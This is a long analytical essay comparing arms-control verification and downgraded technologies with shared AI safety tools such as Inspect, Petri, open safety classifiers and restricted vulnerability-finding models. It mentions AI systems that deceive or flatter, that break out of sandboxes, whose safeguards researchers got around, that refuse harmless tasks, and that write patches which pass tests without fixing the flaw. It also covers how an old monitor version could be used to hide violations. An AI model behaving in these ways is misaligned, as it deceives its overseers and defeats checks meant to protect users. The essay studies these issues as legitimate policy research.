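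The Carnegie Endowment (2021) concluded that without Russia the Open Skies Treaty would have only a symbolic function. Katarina Kertysova of the European Leadership Network disagreed in the Arms Control Association's *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws*, seeing continuing value in flights over Ukraine, Georgia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, and in special flights during a crisis. These benefits are real but much smaller than what the members had in mind when they signed. The count of 32 remaining members out of 34 greatly overstates how much participation survived, because the two that left were the ones the others most wanted to observe or have on their side.

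The smaller members had no equivalent system. They could buy satellite images or rely on the United States, but neither gave them jointly taken pictures of Russian territory that Russia had helped to authenticate.

### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has never taken effect because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Even so, most of the 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories planned around the world are running. Some stations measure vibrations in the ground, others detect sound waves in the ocean or very low-pitched sounds in the air, and the rest sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

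The designers aimed for the network to detect an explosion of about 1 kiloton (1,000 tonnes of TNT) anywhere on Earth. In hard rock, a blast of that size shakes the ground about as much as a magnitude 4 earthquake. Unlike the Open Skies cap, this threshold is a minimum, so nobody has to degrade a station that can detect smaller explosions. The network has improved as hosts added stations and analysts developed better methods, and in much of the world it can now detect explosions well below 1 kiloton.

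North Korea has conducted six nuclear tests. The first, in October 2006, had a magnitude of about 4.1 and probably a yield of less than 1 kiloton. More than 20 of the monitoring network's stations recorded it, although the network was far from complete. The sixth, in September 2017, had a magnitude of about 6.1, and more than 100 stations recorded it.

The air samplers did less well. Vibrations can reveal an explosion, but radioactive gas is the best proof that it was nuclear. The network found gas that scientists could clearly link to a test after the explosions of 2006 and 2013, and the 2013 detection came almost two months after the explosion. If a tester seals the tunnel well, little gas may escape.

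A determined state could also try to muffle a small test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In theory, this can weaken the signal by a factor of up to 70, making a 1-kiloton blast look like one of about 14 tonnes. Digging such a cavity in secret and keeping the gas inside would be difficult. Very small tests are harder to rule out. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to a complete ban, but the shared network had produced no public evidence to settle the matter.

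The US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that American national technical means, which include satellites and secret sensors, were superior to the international network and could focus on the countries of greatest concern. The treaty lets members use evidence from such systems when they request an inspection, so a state can support the shared network without giving up the use of its own.

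Although the network is less capable, states have good reasons to trust its data. Every signatory can receive the raw measurements and have its own scientists analyse them. Digital signatures expose later changes to the data, and a false reading from one station would conflict with readings from others. The organisation that runs the network also leaves it to governments to decide whether an event was a nuclear test, so they can disagree about what a measurement means without doubting the instrument.

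Hosts can still interfere. Several Russian stations stopped sending data on radioactivity after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019. Everyone could see that the data had stopped, which was informative in itself, but the missing measurements might have shown what happened.

More than 180 states have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but there is little sign that the modest performance of its monitoring network attracted them. Negotiators had to limit the network's cost, but no major power is known to have joined because the sensors were weak. Their weakness may even have helped prevent the treaty's most important ratification, that of the United States. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents argued that nobody could reliably detect small tests. A more sensitive network would have answered part of that objection.

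This suggests negotiating a minimum capability for a shared AI monitor instead of a maximum. Members could require the monitor to catch at least 90 percent of a set of planted violations and let anyone contribute improvements. A maximum would still make sense for tools that become more intrusive as they improve, such as cameras. It would make less sense for earthquake sensors, which can detect fainter explosions as they improve but still reveal few other secrets.

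### The GPS signal that the United States made worse

The US armed forces built GPS for themselves and gave civilians a free signal. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its position, and a receiver calculates its distance from the satellite using the time the signal took to arrive. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a clock error of 100 billionths of a second makes the distance wrong by 30 metres.

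From 1990, the United States deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signal to keep enemies from using it to aim weapons, a practice it called selective availability. Civilian receivers were then accurate to within only about 100 metres 95 percent of the time, while military receivers could remove the errors with secret keys.

The policy soon hurt the United States itself. Many American soldiers used civilian receivers in the Gulf War of 1990–91 because the military did not have enough of its own, so the government switched the errors off during the conflict and restored them afterwards.

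Civilian users found a simple way around the limit. Suppose a receiver at a known position on a harbour wall should be 21,000,000 metres from a satellite, but the signal gives a distance of 21,000,060. The receiver broadcasts a correction of minus 60 metres, and a nearby ship applies it to its own measurement. Corrections for several satellites can reduce the ship's error to a few metres. The US Coast Guard built a network to broadcast these corrections, so one part of the government was paying to remove errors that another part was adding.

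President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals on 1 May 2000. Civilian positions became roughly ten times as accurate, and the armed forces planned to deny the signal only in particular regions when necessary. As the sole owner of GPS, the United States could remove the limit overnight, while Open Skies members took years to agree on digital cameras. It had also kept the limit in place for ten years without giving users a say.

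Rival systems went ahead even after the United States stopped adding deliberate errors to the civilian GPS signal. Russia already had GLONASS, which did not degrade its civilian signal. The European Union approved its Galileo system in 2002, almost two years after the errors ended, and China completed a global system called BeiDou in 2020. The errors, known as selective availability, had shown other governments that the United States could weaken the signal, and ending them did not remove the concern that a foreign military controlled it. These governments also wanted military independence and work for their own industries. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would be unable to add the errors, but by then the European and Chinese projects were well under way.

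Civilians used GPS despite its weak signal, because it was free and still better than most alternatives. If the weakness persuaded anyone, it was the American military, which owned the system and was more comfortable sharing a weaker version. A leading AI developer might likewise release a degraded monitor that it would otherwise keep to itself. Its rivals might use the monitor for a while, but they would have good reason to build their own.

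### Export-grade encryption

In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption much like a weapon. Companies could sell it at home, but products for most foreign customers had to use keys short enough for American intelligence agencies to break. Web browsers came in a domestic version with 128-bit keys and an export version with 40-bit keys.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, tried enough of them to break a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student in California, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, far too many for either of them to search.

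As with GPS, the American government let foreigners have the weaker encryption because it was weak, but foreign customers had no reason to prefer it and could often get something better elsewhere. Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, wrote a free encryption library that American export rules did not cover, and it later became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The rules held back American companies without keeping strong encryption from anyone who looked for it.

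The government relaxed most of the rules in 2000, but the weak encryption remained in the software. Servers kept supporting it so that old browsers could still connect, and few people thought about it again until 2015.

In March of that year, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on which encryption to use. An attacker between them could change the browser's request to ask for an export-grade key. Because of a flaw, many browsers accepted this weak key even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then break the key and read or alter the traffic. The researchers broke one in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing power. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates, including that of the US National Security Agency, would still supply such keys.

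Logjam, which another team announced in May, exploited a similar weakness in a different way of agreeing on keys. The flaw was in the protocol itself, so even a browser with no programming error could be attacked. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After about a week of calculations on that number, the researchers could break a single connection in around a minute. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable at first.

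The people at risk in 2015 included Americans whom the export rules had never applied to, even though their browsers could use strong encryption. The attacker only had to make both ends of a connection fall back to weak encryption. By contrast, an old film camera on an Open Skies aircraft did not harm members that had digital ones.

A shared AI tool could have the same problem if its users keep an old version for partners who haven't upgraded. If two states replace their monitor but still accept reports from the previous version, a state that wants to hide a violation can claim that its upgrade failed and run the old monitor, which it already knows how to evade. An agreement to raise the tool's capability therefore needs a date after which nobody accepts results from the weaker version.

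## How open-source AI safety tools won or lost users

In the 1990s, foreign customers could usually buy only weak encryption from American companies. AI developers and governments today have more choice of safety tools, because many are free and an organisation that dislikes them can often write its own. Some organisations have explained why they adopted or dropped a shared tool, and their reasons give limited evidence about whether anyone wants a tool because it is weak.

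### How Inspect separates the test from the model

UK AISI released its evaluation framework Inspect as open-source software in May 2024 and runs many of its own frontier evaluations on it, according to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. A typical Inspect test has a dataset of questions, a solver and a scorer. The solver sets out how the model works on each question, including the instructions it gets and the tools it may use, and the scorer grades the answers.

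Engineers call this surrounding software the harness. The model is a setting that the user fills in when starting the test, so an institute can run last year's test on this week's model by changing the model name. The harness doesn't become outdated when a better model appears, and two rivals can share it without sharing a model.

According to its documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect* lets other people supply new elicitation and scoring techniques as separate packages. A company could run the common tests and keep its best techniques in a private package.

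### Evaluators that gave up their own software

Apollo Research, now one of the assessors working inside OpenAI, had built its own framework and run tens of thousands of test samples on it. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why Apollo switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. Its staff had found converting their tests into their partners' formats painful. They also thought it wasteful for every group to solve the same problems separately, such as how to build a secure sandbox for an agent. Inspect already had some features Apollo's own software lacked, including web browsing tools.

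Apollo's main worry about adopting Inspect was losing control. It would have to accept design decisions it disagreed with, wait for others to add features and spend weeks converting old tests. Good maintenance helped overcome this worry. Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them.

METR's *Vivaria* says the organisation is also switching from Vivaria, its own open-source framework, to Inspect, and recommends Inspect for new projects. Allaire, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, describes Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests, as joint work by AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. American government staff use at least some of the library. A funding proposal on the grants site Manifund mentions detailed feedback on it from six AISI employees and two CAISI employees.

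Nobody seems to have published a count of the organisations that use Inspect. Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect* recorded 1,281 stars and 286 forks on the code-sharing site GitHub in about September 2025. A star is little more than a bookmark, and a fork is a copy that may never have been used. The statements from Apollo and METR are better evidence, because each organisation gave up software it had paid to develop. But neither is a rival of the British government, so their statements can't show what a suspicious state would accept.

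### What national institutes tested together

In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B, using both Inspect and Moonshot, the Singaporean platform. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that their first results differed. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore got 89.9 percent and the United States got 96.4. The teams compared their code and found that they extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on answer length. After they fixed this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2.

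On a reading test, the model scored 82.7 out of 100 when the Americans ran it and 73.3 when the British did. The scores differed because the Americans had spent longer improving their instructions and had told the model to reason step by step, not because anyone had made a mistake. Governments that share a harness can still differ in how well they use it, and one with less skilled testers might underestimate a rival's model.

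Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise in February 2025. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. The group tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. Human reviewers found errors in the automated grading, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. For the cybersecurity tests, the institutes agreed beforehand to use Inspect and common instructions, which shortened the review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

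The same nine participants ran a third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore used Moonshot to run 156 tasks in each of nine languages and see whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. A large closed model passed about 46 percent of the tasks and a smaller open-weight one about 23 percent. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to finish it, so not every failure involved harmful behaviour.

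In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two separate models graded the agents, and human reviewers checked the grades. The large closed judge disagreed with the humans in about 23 percent of cases and the smaller open-weight judge in about 28 percent. The judges were too lenient in most languages. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. A weak AI judge can therefore make a harness give false assurance, even though the rest of the software needs no intelligence.

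The settings can also go out of date. In the cybersecurity part, AISI, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office used Inspect to give hacking tasks to two open-weight models. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of words that models process. Doubling the limit hardly helped these models, but UK AISI warns that a low limit could understate what more capable ones can do. The models also hit faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. Consortium members would need to recheck such settings with each new generation of models, but this is much easier than agreeing on a new shared model.

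### How far behind the tested models were

The network didn't report how far its test models were behind the frontier. Llama-3.1 405B was about three months old when the first exercise began, and OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in the meantime. Gemma 2 27B was much smaller than the leading models of early 2025 and probably further behind. The network kept the names of all six models in the third exercise secret, so outsiders can't estimate how far behind they were.

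Open-weight models had a practical advantage because each institute could run its own copy, and nobody had to guard the model from the others. The network also treated the exercises as practice and told readers not to judge the models' safety by the results. Working on models behind the frontier may have made it easier to start cooperating. But the same software can test frontier models, and AISI uses Inspect for that.

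These tests also took place among governments on fairly good terms. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members of the network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and China is not among them. The United States is a member, and CAISI built software used in the cybersecurity tests, but the network did not name the country among the participants in the third exercise.

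### Released safeguards and the ones their makers keep

A safeguard classifier contains a model, so unlike a harness, it can fall behind the best AI systems. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight classifiers called gpt-oss-safeguard, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The user writes a policy, such as a rule against fake product reviews, and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it. Older classifiers learn a fixed policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy requires retraining them.

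OpenAI had developed this method for Safety Reasoner, a system it uses on its own products. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says the released models use the same approach, but they are built on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, so releasing them disclosed nothing from its closed models.

OpenAI published a direct comparison in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the hardest of its three tests, a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The other two used the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the harmful texts and raises few false alarms.

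| Model | Several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation test (F1) | ToxicChat, a public test (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The released and internal systems score practically the same on the 2022 test, but the internal system, Safety Reasoner, leads by about six points on the harder test. The 2022 result alone would therefore suggest that OpenAI had released its best classifier. The six-point gap may still reflect only a small difference on any one policy. If each text came with five policies and the mistakes were independent, the scores would mean about 86 percent accuracy per policy for the larger released model and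 88 percent for Safety Reasoner.

Specialised training raised the larger open model's score by almost 14 points, closing about 70 percent of the gap to Safety Reasoner. It also put both released models slightly ahead of GPT-5, one of the most capable models then on sale. These results support Bengio's view that a guardrail can do well with less general ability than the systems around it. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the hardest one used OpenAI's own policies and labels.

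OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat the released models, which also need a lot of computing power. To reduce computing, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the texts that Safety Reasoner should examine, but safety reasoning has still taken up to 16 percent of the total computing for some of its recent launches. A strong safeguard may be too expensive for a small website to run even when the model is free.

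Meta's Llama Guard is another open-weight classifier that lets users supply their own policy. There seems to be no public comparison with the systems Meta uses internally, so outsiders can't tell how far Llama Guard lags behind them.

The non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) helped OpenAI release its classifiers. OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox founded it in February 2025, and it has $27 million, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. ROOST found out what developers needed, tested the models, helped write the documentation and set up a community where users can compare results. ROOST emphasises in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that everyone can now study a core part of OpenAI's safety system. OpenAI names SafetyKit, Tomoro and Discord as early testers, but this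 is little evidence of how many organisations use the models in their daily work.

### Petri and its rented intelligence

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests whether models deceive, flatter or help with harmful requests. It uses one AI model, the auditor, to question another, the target. It comes with more than 170 ready-made scenarios. In one, the auditor plays a user having a manic episode, to see whether the target flatters that user. The auditor can continue for up to 30 turns, and can go back and try another approach if the target resists. A third model, the judge, then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on up to 38 kinds of behaviour.

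Petri's user chooses the auditor, the judge and the model being tested. In an example in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, two Claude models audit and judge a model from OpenAI. Petri runs on Inspect, so a group could keep it at the frontier by naming a newer auditor and judge. In Petri's first published trial, Anthropic applied it to 14 frontier models. According to Anthropic, AISI later made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research.

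Using a frontier model as the auditor or judge makes the test dependent on the company that runs that model. Petri generates harmful requests by design, and Meridian Labs warns that providers may block accounts that generate too many. Petri can also write the beginning of the target's answer to see how the target continues, but this is off by default because many frontier models no longer support it. A consortium could avoid depending on a provider by using an open-weight judge, but that judge would be less capable.

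### Why the Perspective API is closing

Perspective had become a standard tool long before these others existed. Google's Jigsaw unit launched it in 2017. A website sends it a comment, and it returns a score between 0 and 1 for how toxic the comment is. In 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day, by Jigsaw's count.

Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to check their models' output and remove harmful training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). If this statement by the tool's owner is correct, three of Google's rivals were willing to send text to Google's servers to use a shared safety tool.

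Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that the service will end on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw took its last requests for access in February and won't help users move to another tool. It says it is ending the service because its own mission has changed and because, now that AI is more capable, there is "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area".

No one appears to have measured where Perspective's users went. On a support page, staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, direct them to the company's AI plugin, which can use general language models. They say the plugin does everything Perspective did and adapts better to each community. One forum owner had found Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate and was still relying on Perspective. Staff told the owner to try a newer version of Gemini. This user, at least, needed a capable enough alternative before replacing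 Perspective.

Researchers kept using Perspective for years despite its serious weaknesses. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) examined 241 papers that used or studied it. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. It detected hate speech poorly in realistic tests, but academic models did even worse. Researchers also stayed with it because their colleagues used it, which made results easier to compare.

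The scores were less comparable than they seemed, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. The new scores also altered the ranking of 37 language models. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain, since people keep inventing new slurs. But an upgrade to a shared test can make a model look safer when the model hasn't changed. Members would need to number every version and run the old and new ones side by side for a while.

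Wide use also spread Perspective's errors. It wrongly flagged a lot of African-American English, and some developers used it both to filter their training data and to grade the models trained on what was left. Those models learned less about the speech Perspective had removed, and a test based on Perspective couldn't reveal the loss.

### What users were looking for

Being free clearly helped Perspective, which also replied in about a tenth of a second and gave researchers a larger quota on request. But price doesn't explain why Apollo and METR changed software, because they already had working frameworks and had to spend staff time on the move. They could expect to save time later, when somebody else would do much of the upkeep.

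Maintenance may matter more than price for tools that people use for years. Apollo switched partly because it expected AISI to maintain Inspect for at least a few years. The Manifund proposal points out that researchers who publish a new test have little incentive to keep checking and repairing it. AISI pays Arcadia Impact to check and repair the tests in Inspect Evals, according to Jay, who heads technology and standards for the library. Users therefore depend on one government's budget. Hartmann and colleagues recommend spreading the cost of such tools over several institutions.

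Perspective's popularity shows that a tool doesn't have to be open to win users. Openness becomes important when the owner stops supporting the tool. If Britain stopped funding Inspect, its users could keep the code and maintain it themselves. Perspective's users have no copy of its model, so Hartmann and colleagues saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text before the shutdown.

Owners sometimes try to make a tool more neutral by transferring it to another organization. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people across the industry would see its results as credible. Meta similarly transferred its testing platform Dynabench to the industry body MLCommons in 2022. It's too early to know whether Petri will gain users from the handover, and AISI was already using it while Anthropic was in charge. Neutrality probably matters more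 for a tool used to evaluate rival products than for one that filters rude comments.

Better features were one of Apollo's reasons, and the forum owner found an older Gemini inadequate, so capability mattered to both. None of these users asked for a less capable tool or rejected one for being too capable. But they could examine the tool or stop using it, and none of them had to let a hostile state's software into its data centres, so their choices are weak evidence about what rival governments would do.

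OpenAI may have been more willing to release its open classifiers because they were weaker than Safety Reasoner, which it kept internal. It may have found it easier to share models that revealed nothing about its closed systems. OpenAI hasn't said so, and there could be simpler reasons, such as the cost of running Safety Reasoner. Users who could afford to run it would presumably have taken it if OpenAI had offered it.

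## Finding software flaws with restricted frontier models or weaker open ones

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its best model for finding software flaws to a group of vetted defenders and left everyone else with weaker models. Many outside the group said they wanted the stronger one. Seven months of results give some idea of what its extra capability achieved.

### Who joined Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme and the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The outside launch partners were JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and nine technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

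Anthropic offered members up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Members could scan their own software and open-source projects. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Several members are close competitors. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell rival cloud services, and Google's AI models compete with Anthropic's. They were willing to use a rival's frontier tool, but they did not govern it. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run this work, but in October Anthropic was still running the programme.

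Mythos Preview found flaws that older methods had missed for years. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

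### What excluded governments wanted

At first no European Union institution belonged to the programme, although Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, wanted access "on equal terms", according to ClawdBytes (2026).

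Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, told Politico that her staff had learned how the model worked from talks with Anthropic but had not been able to test it. According to The Decoder, she also called it an urgent question whether such powerful tools would reach the open market. She seems to have been worried both about lacking access to the tool and about it becoming available to everyone.

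In late May, European Commission officials arranged to visit Anthropic in San Francisco and ask for access to its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic then agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Within two weeks, the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, according to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026). Anthropic suspended the models worldwide. The government acted after Amazon researchers got around the safeguards on the public version, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Cisco and some other early members kept the older preview, but ENISA lost its access, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after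 US order* (Constantin, 2026).

The US government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use the new model first, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). It lifted the ban on 30 June. By then it faced a lawsuit over the restrictions on foreigners, according to Hale (2026) in *'Way out of line'*. ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until about September and still could not use the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

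While the ban was in force, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing launched models they presented as alternatives, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*.

These governments wanted the best flaw finder, and none asked for a weaker one. In June they learned that an American decision could take the best one away overnight. They might want a weaker tool that nobody could withdraw as a backup, but there is no sign that they would have accepted it in place of Mythos.

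### How OpenAI vets defenders

OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. On 30 April it limited a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026).

OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to work with Europe. IAPP reports that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's side of the discussions, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to share Mythos. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber before Mythos 5, and later received GPT-6 Astra.

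Anthropic and OpenAI now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in the industry. A security firm that fails their vetting may have to compete against firms that passed.

### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic's current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong safeguards let the company offer Fable to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

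Fable's classifiers block high-risk security work, such as writing exploits, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Fable users therefore have a frontier model for most tasks and a weaker one for the most dangerous. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous version, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust.

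Since October, defenders have applied for Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Up to 75 |
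| Specialized | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

Applicants have to prove their identity, and Anthropic normally keeps records of how they use the models to detect misuse. Existing Glasswing members move into the top tier. Volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for the lowest tier, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.

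An earlier version of the programme's rules lets Anthropic turn organisations away because of the legal environment they work in, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities, or the risk that a government could compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria would probably exclude most Chinese organisations, so the programme shares a frontier tool among commercial rivals and friendly governments but not between the two leading AI powers.

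### How much more the strongest model finds

Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 flaws that other people had published. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of them and missed about 190. Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3 percent and missed about 340.

Pogorelec also reports that a security firm, which Anthropic did not name, checked Mythos's confirmed discoveries against other frontier models. The other models had all missed the same sixth of them. At least one other model could find each of the rest, so a defender who used several of them would have found most of what Mythos did.

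The difference may be larger on software that people have already searched thoroughly. Mozilla has scanned its Firefox browser with successive Claude models all year, and each round has left fewer and subtler flaws. Even so, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures.

The best models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). A shared flaw finder one model behind the best might still be very useful, but one from early 2025 would miss most of what current tools find.

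### More flaws than people can fix

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analysed the 2 November version, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them, of which 5,276 remained after Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn entries. According to the ledger, maintainers had fixed 217 of these and had received reports of another 4,866. Anthropic had not yet reported the other 193.

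The backlog is growing quickly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the ledger with its state on 8 September. In eight weeks, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and marked 15 more as fixed.

These figures make the project look less effective than it is. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, and Garrity himself found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also omits flaws that members such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) reports that Epoch AI counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

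Anthropic agrees that finding flaws is no longer the hard part. By October its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It then launched OSS Scanner, a free service that uses its strongest models to scan open-source projects that sign up. The projects' maintainers are left to check the results.

Maintainers have had very different experiences with it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports by early November. Nineteen described no vulnerability, and the other six described minor ones. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, describes in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) how he received 372 reports at one in the morning, with no false alarms that he could spot. He had already fixed everything that an earlier OpenAI tool had found. But he maintains more than a million lines of code as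 a hobby, and his project's policy is to fix any known flaw within 24 hours.

Large organisations can cope with such numbers. In one version of Firefox, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. The work took more than 100 developers about two months, and few open-source projects have nearly that many people.

### Why slow repair makes a stronger finder less valuable

Each month, maintainers can fix only as many flaws as have been found and as they have time for. If a maintainer has time to fix 10 flaws a month, they will fix 10 whether a weaker tool finds 30 or a stronger one finds 60.

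The stronger tool still helps if it finds worse flaws and the maintainer can tell which flaws those are. If 6 of its 60 findings are critical and the weaker tool finds only 3 of those 6, a maintainer who repairs critical flaws first will fix twice as many of them with the stronger tool. Much of this advantage disappears if the reports are hard to rank or many are wrong.

Unrepaired flaws are also a risk because someone else may find them. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in eight weeks, as Garrity had warned would happen while findings waited. Most of the other finders were presumably defenders, but attackers can search the same code. Of the 442 published vulnerabilities, Garrity knows of only two that attackers have used.

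AI could speed up repairs, but so far it is worse at fixing flaws than at finding them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws, with the reduced safeguards that vetted defenders get. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the program's normal behaviour unchanged. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, and the value of frontier access would then depend more on fixing flaws than on finding them.

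Anthropic has set up a fund with $35 million in credits to help open-source projects secure their software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits pay for AI, but many maintainers are short of time.

### What attackers are using

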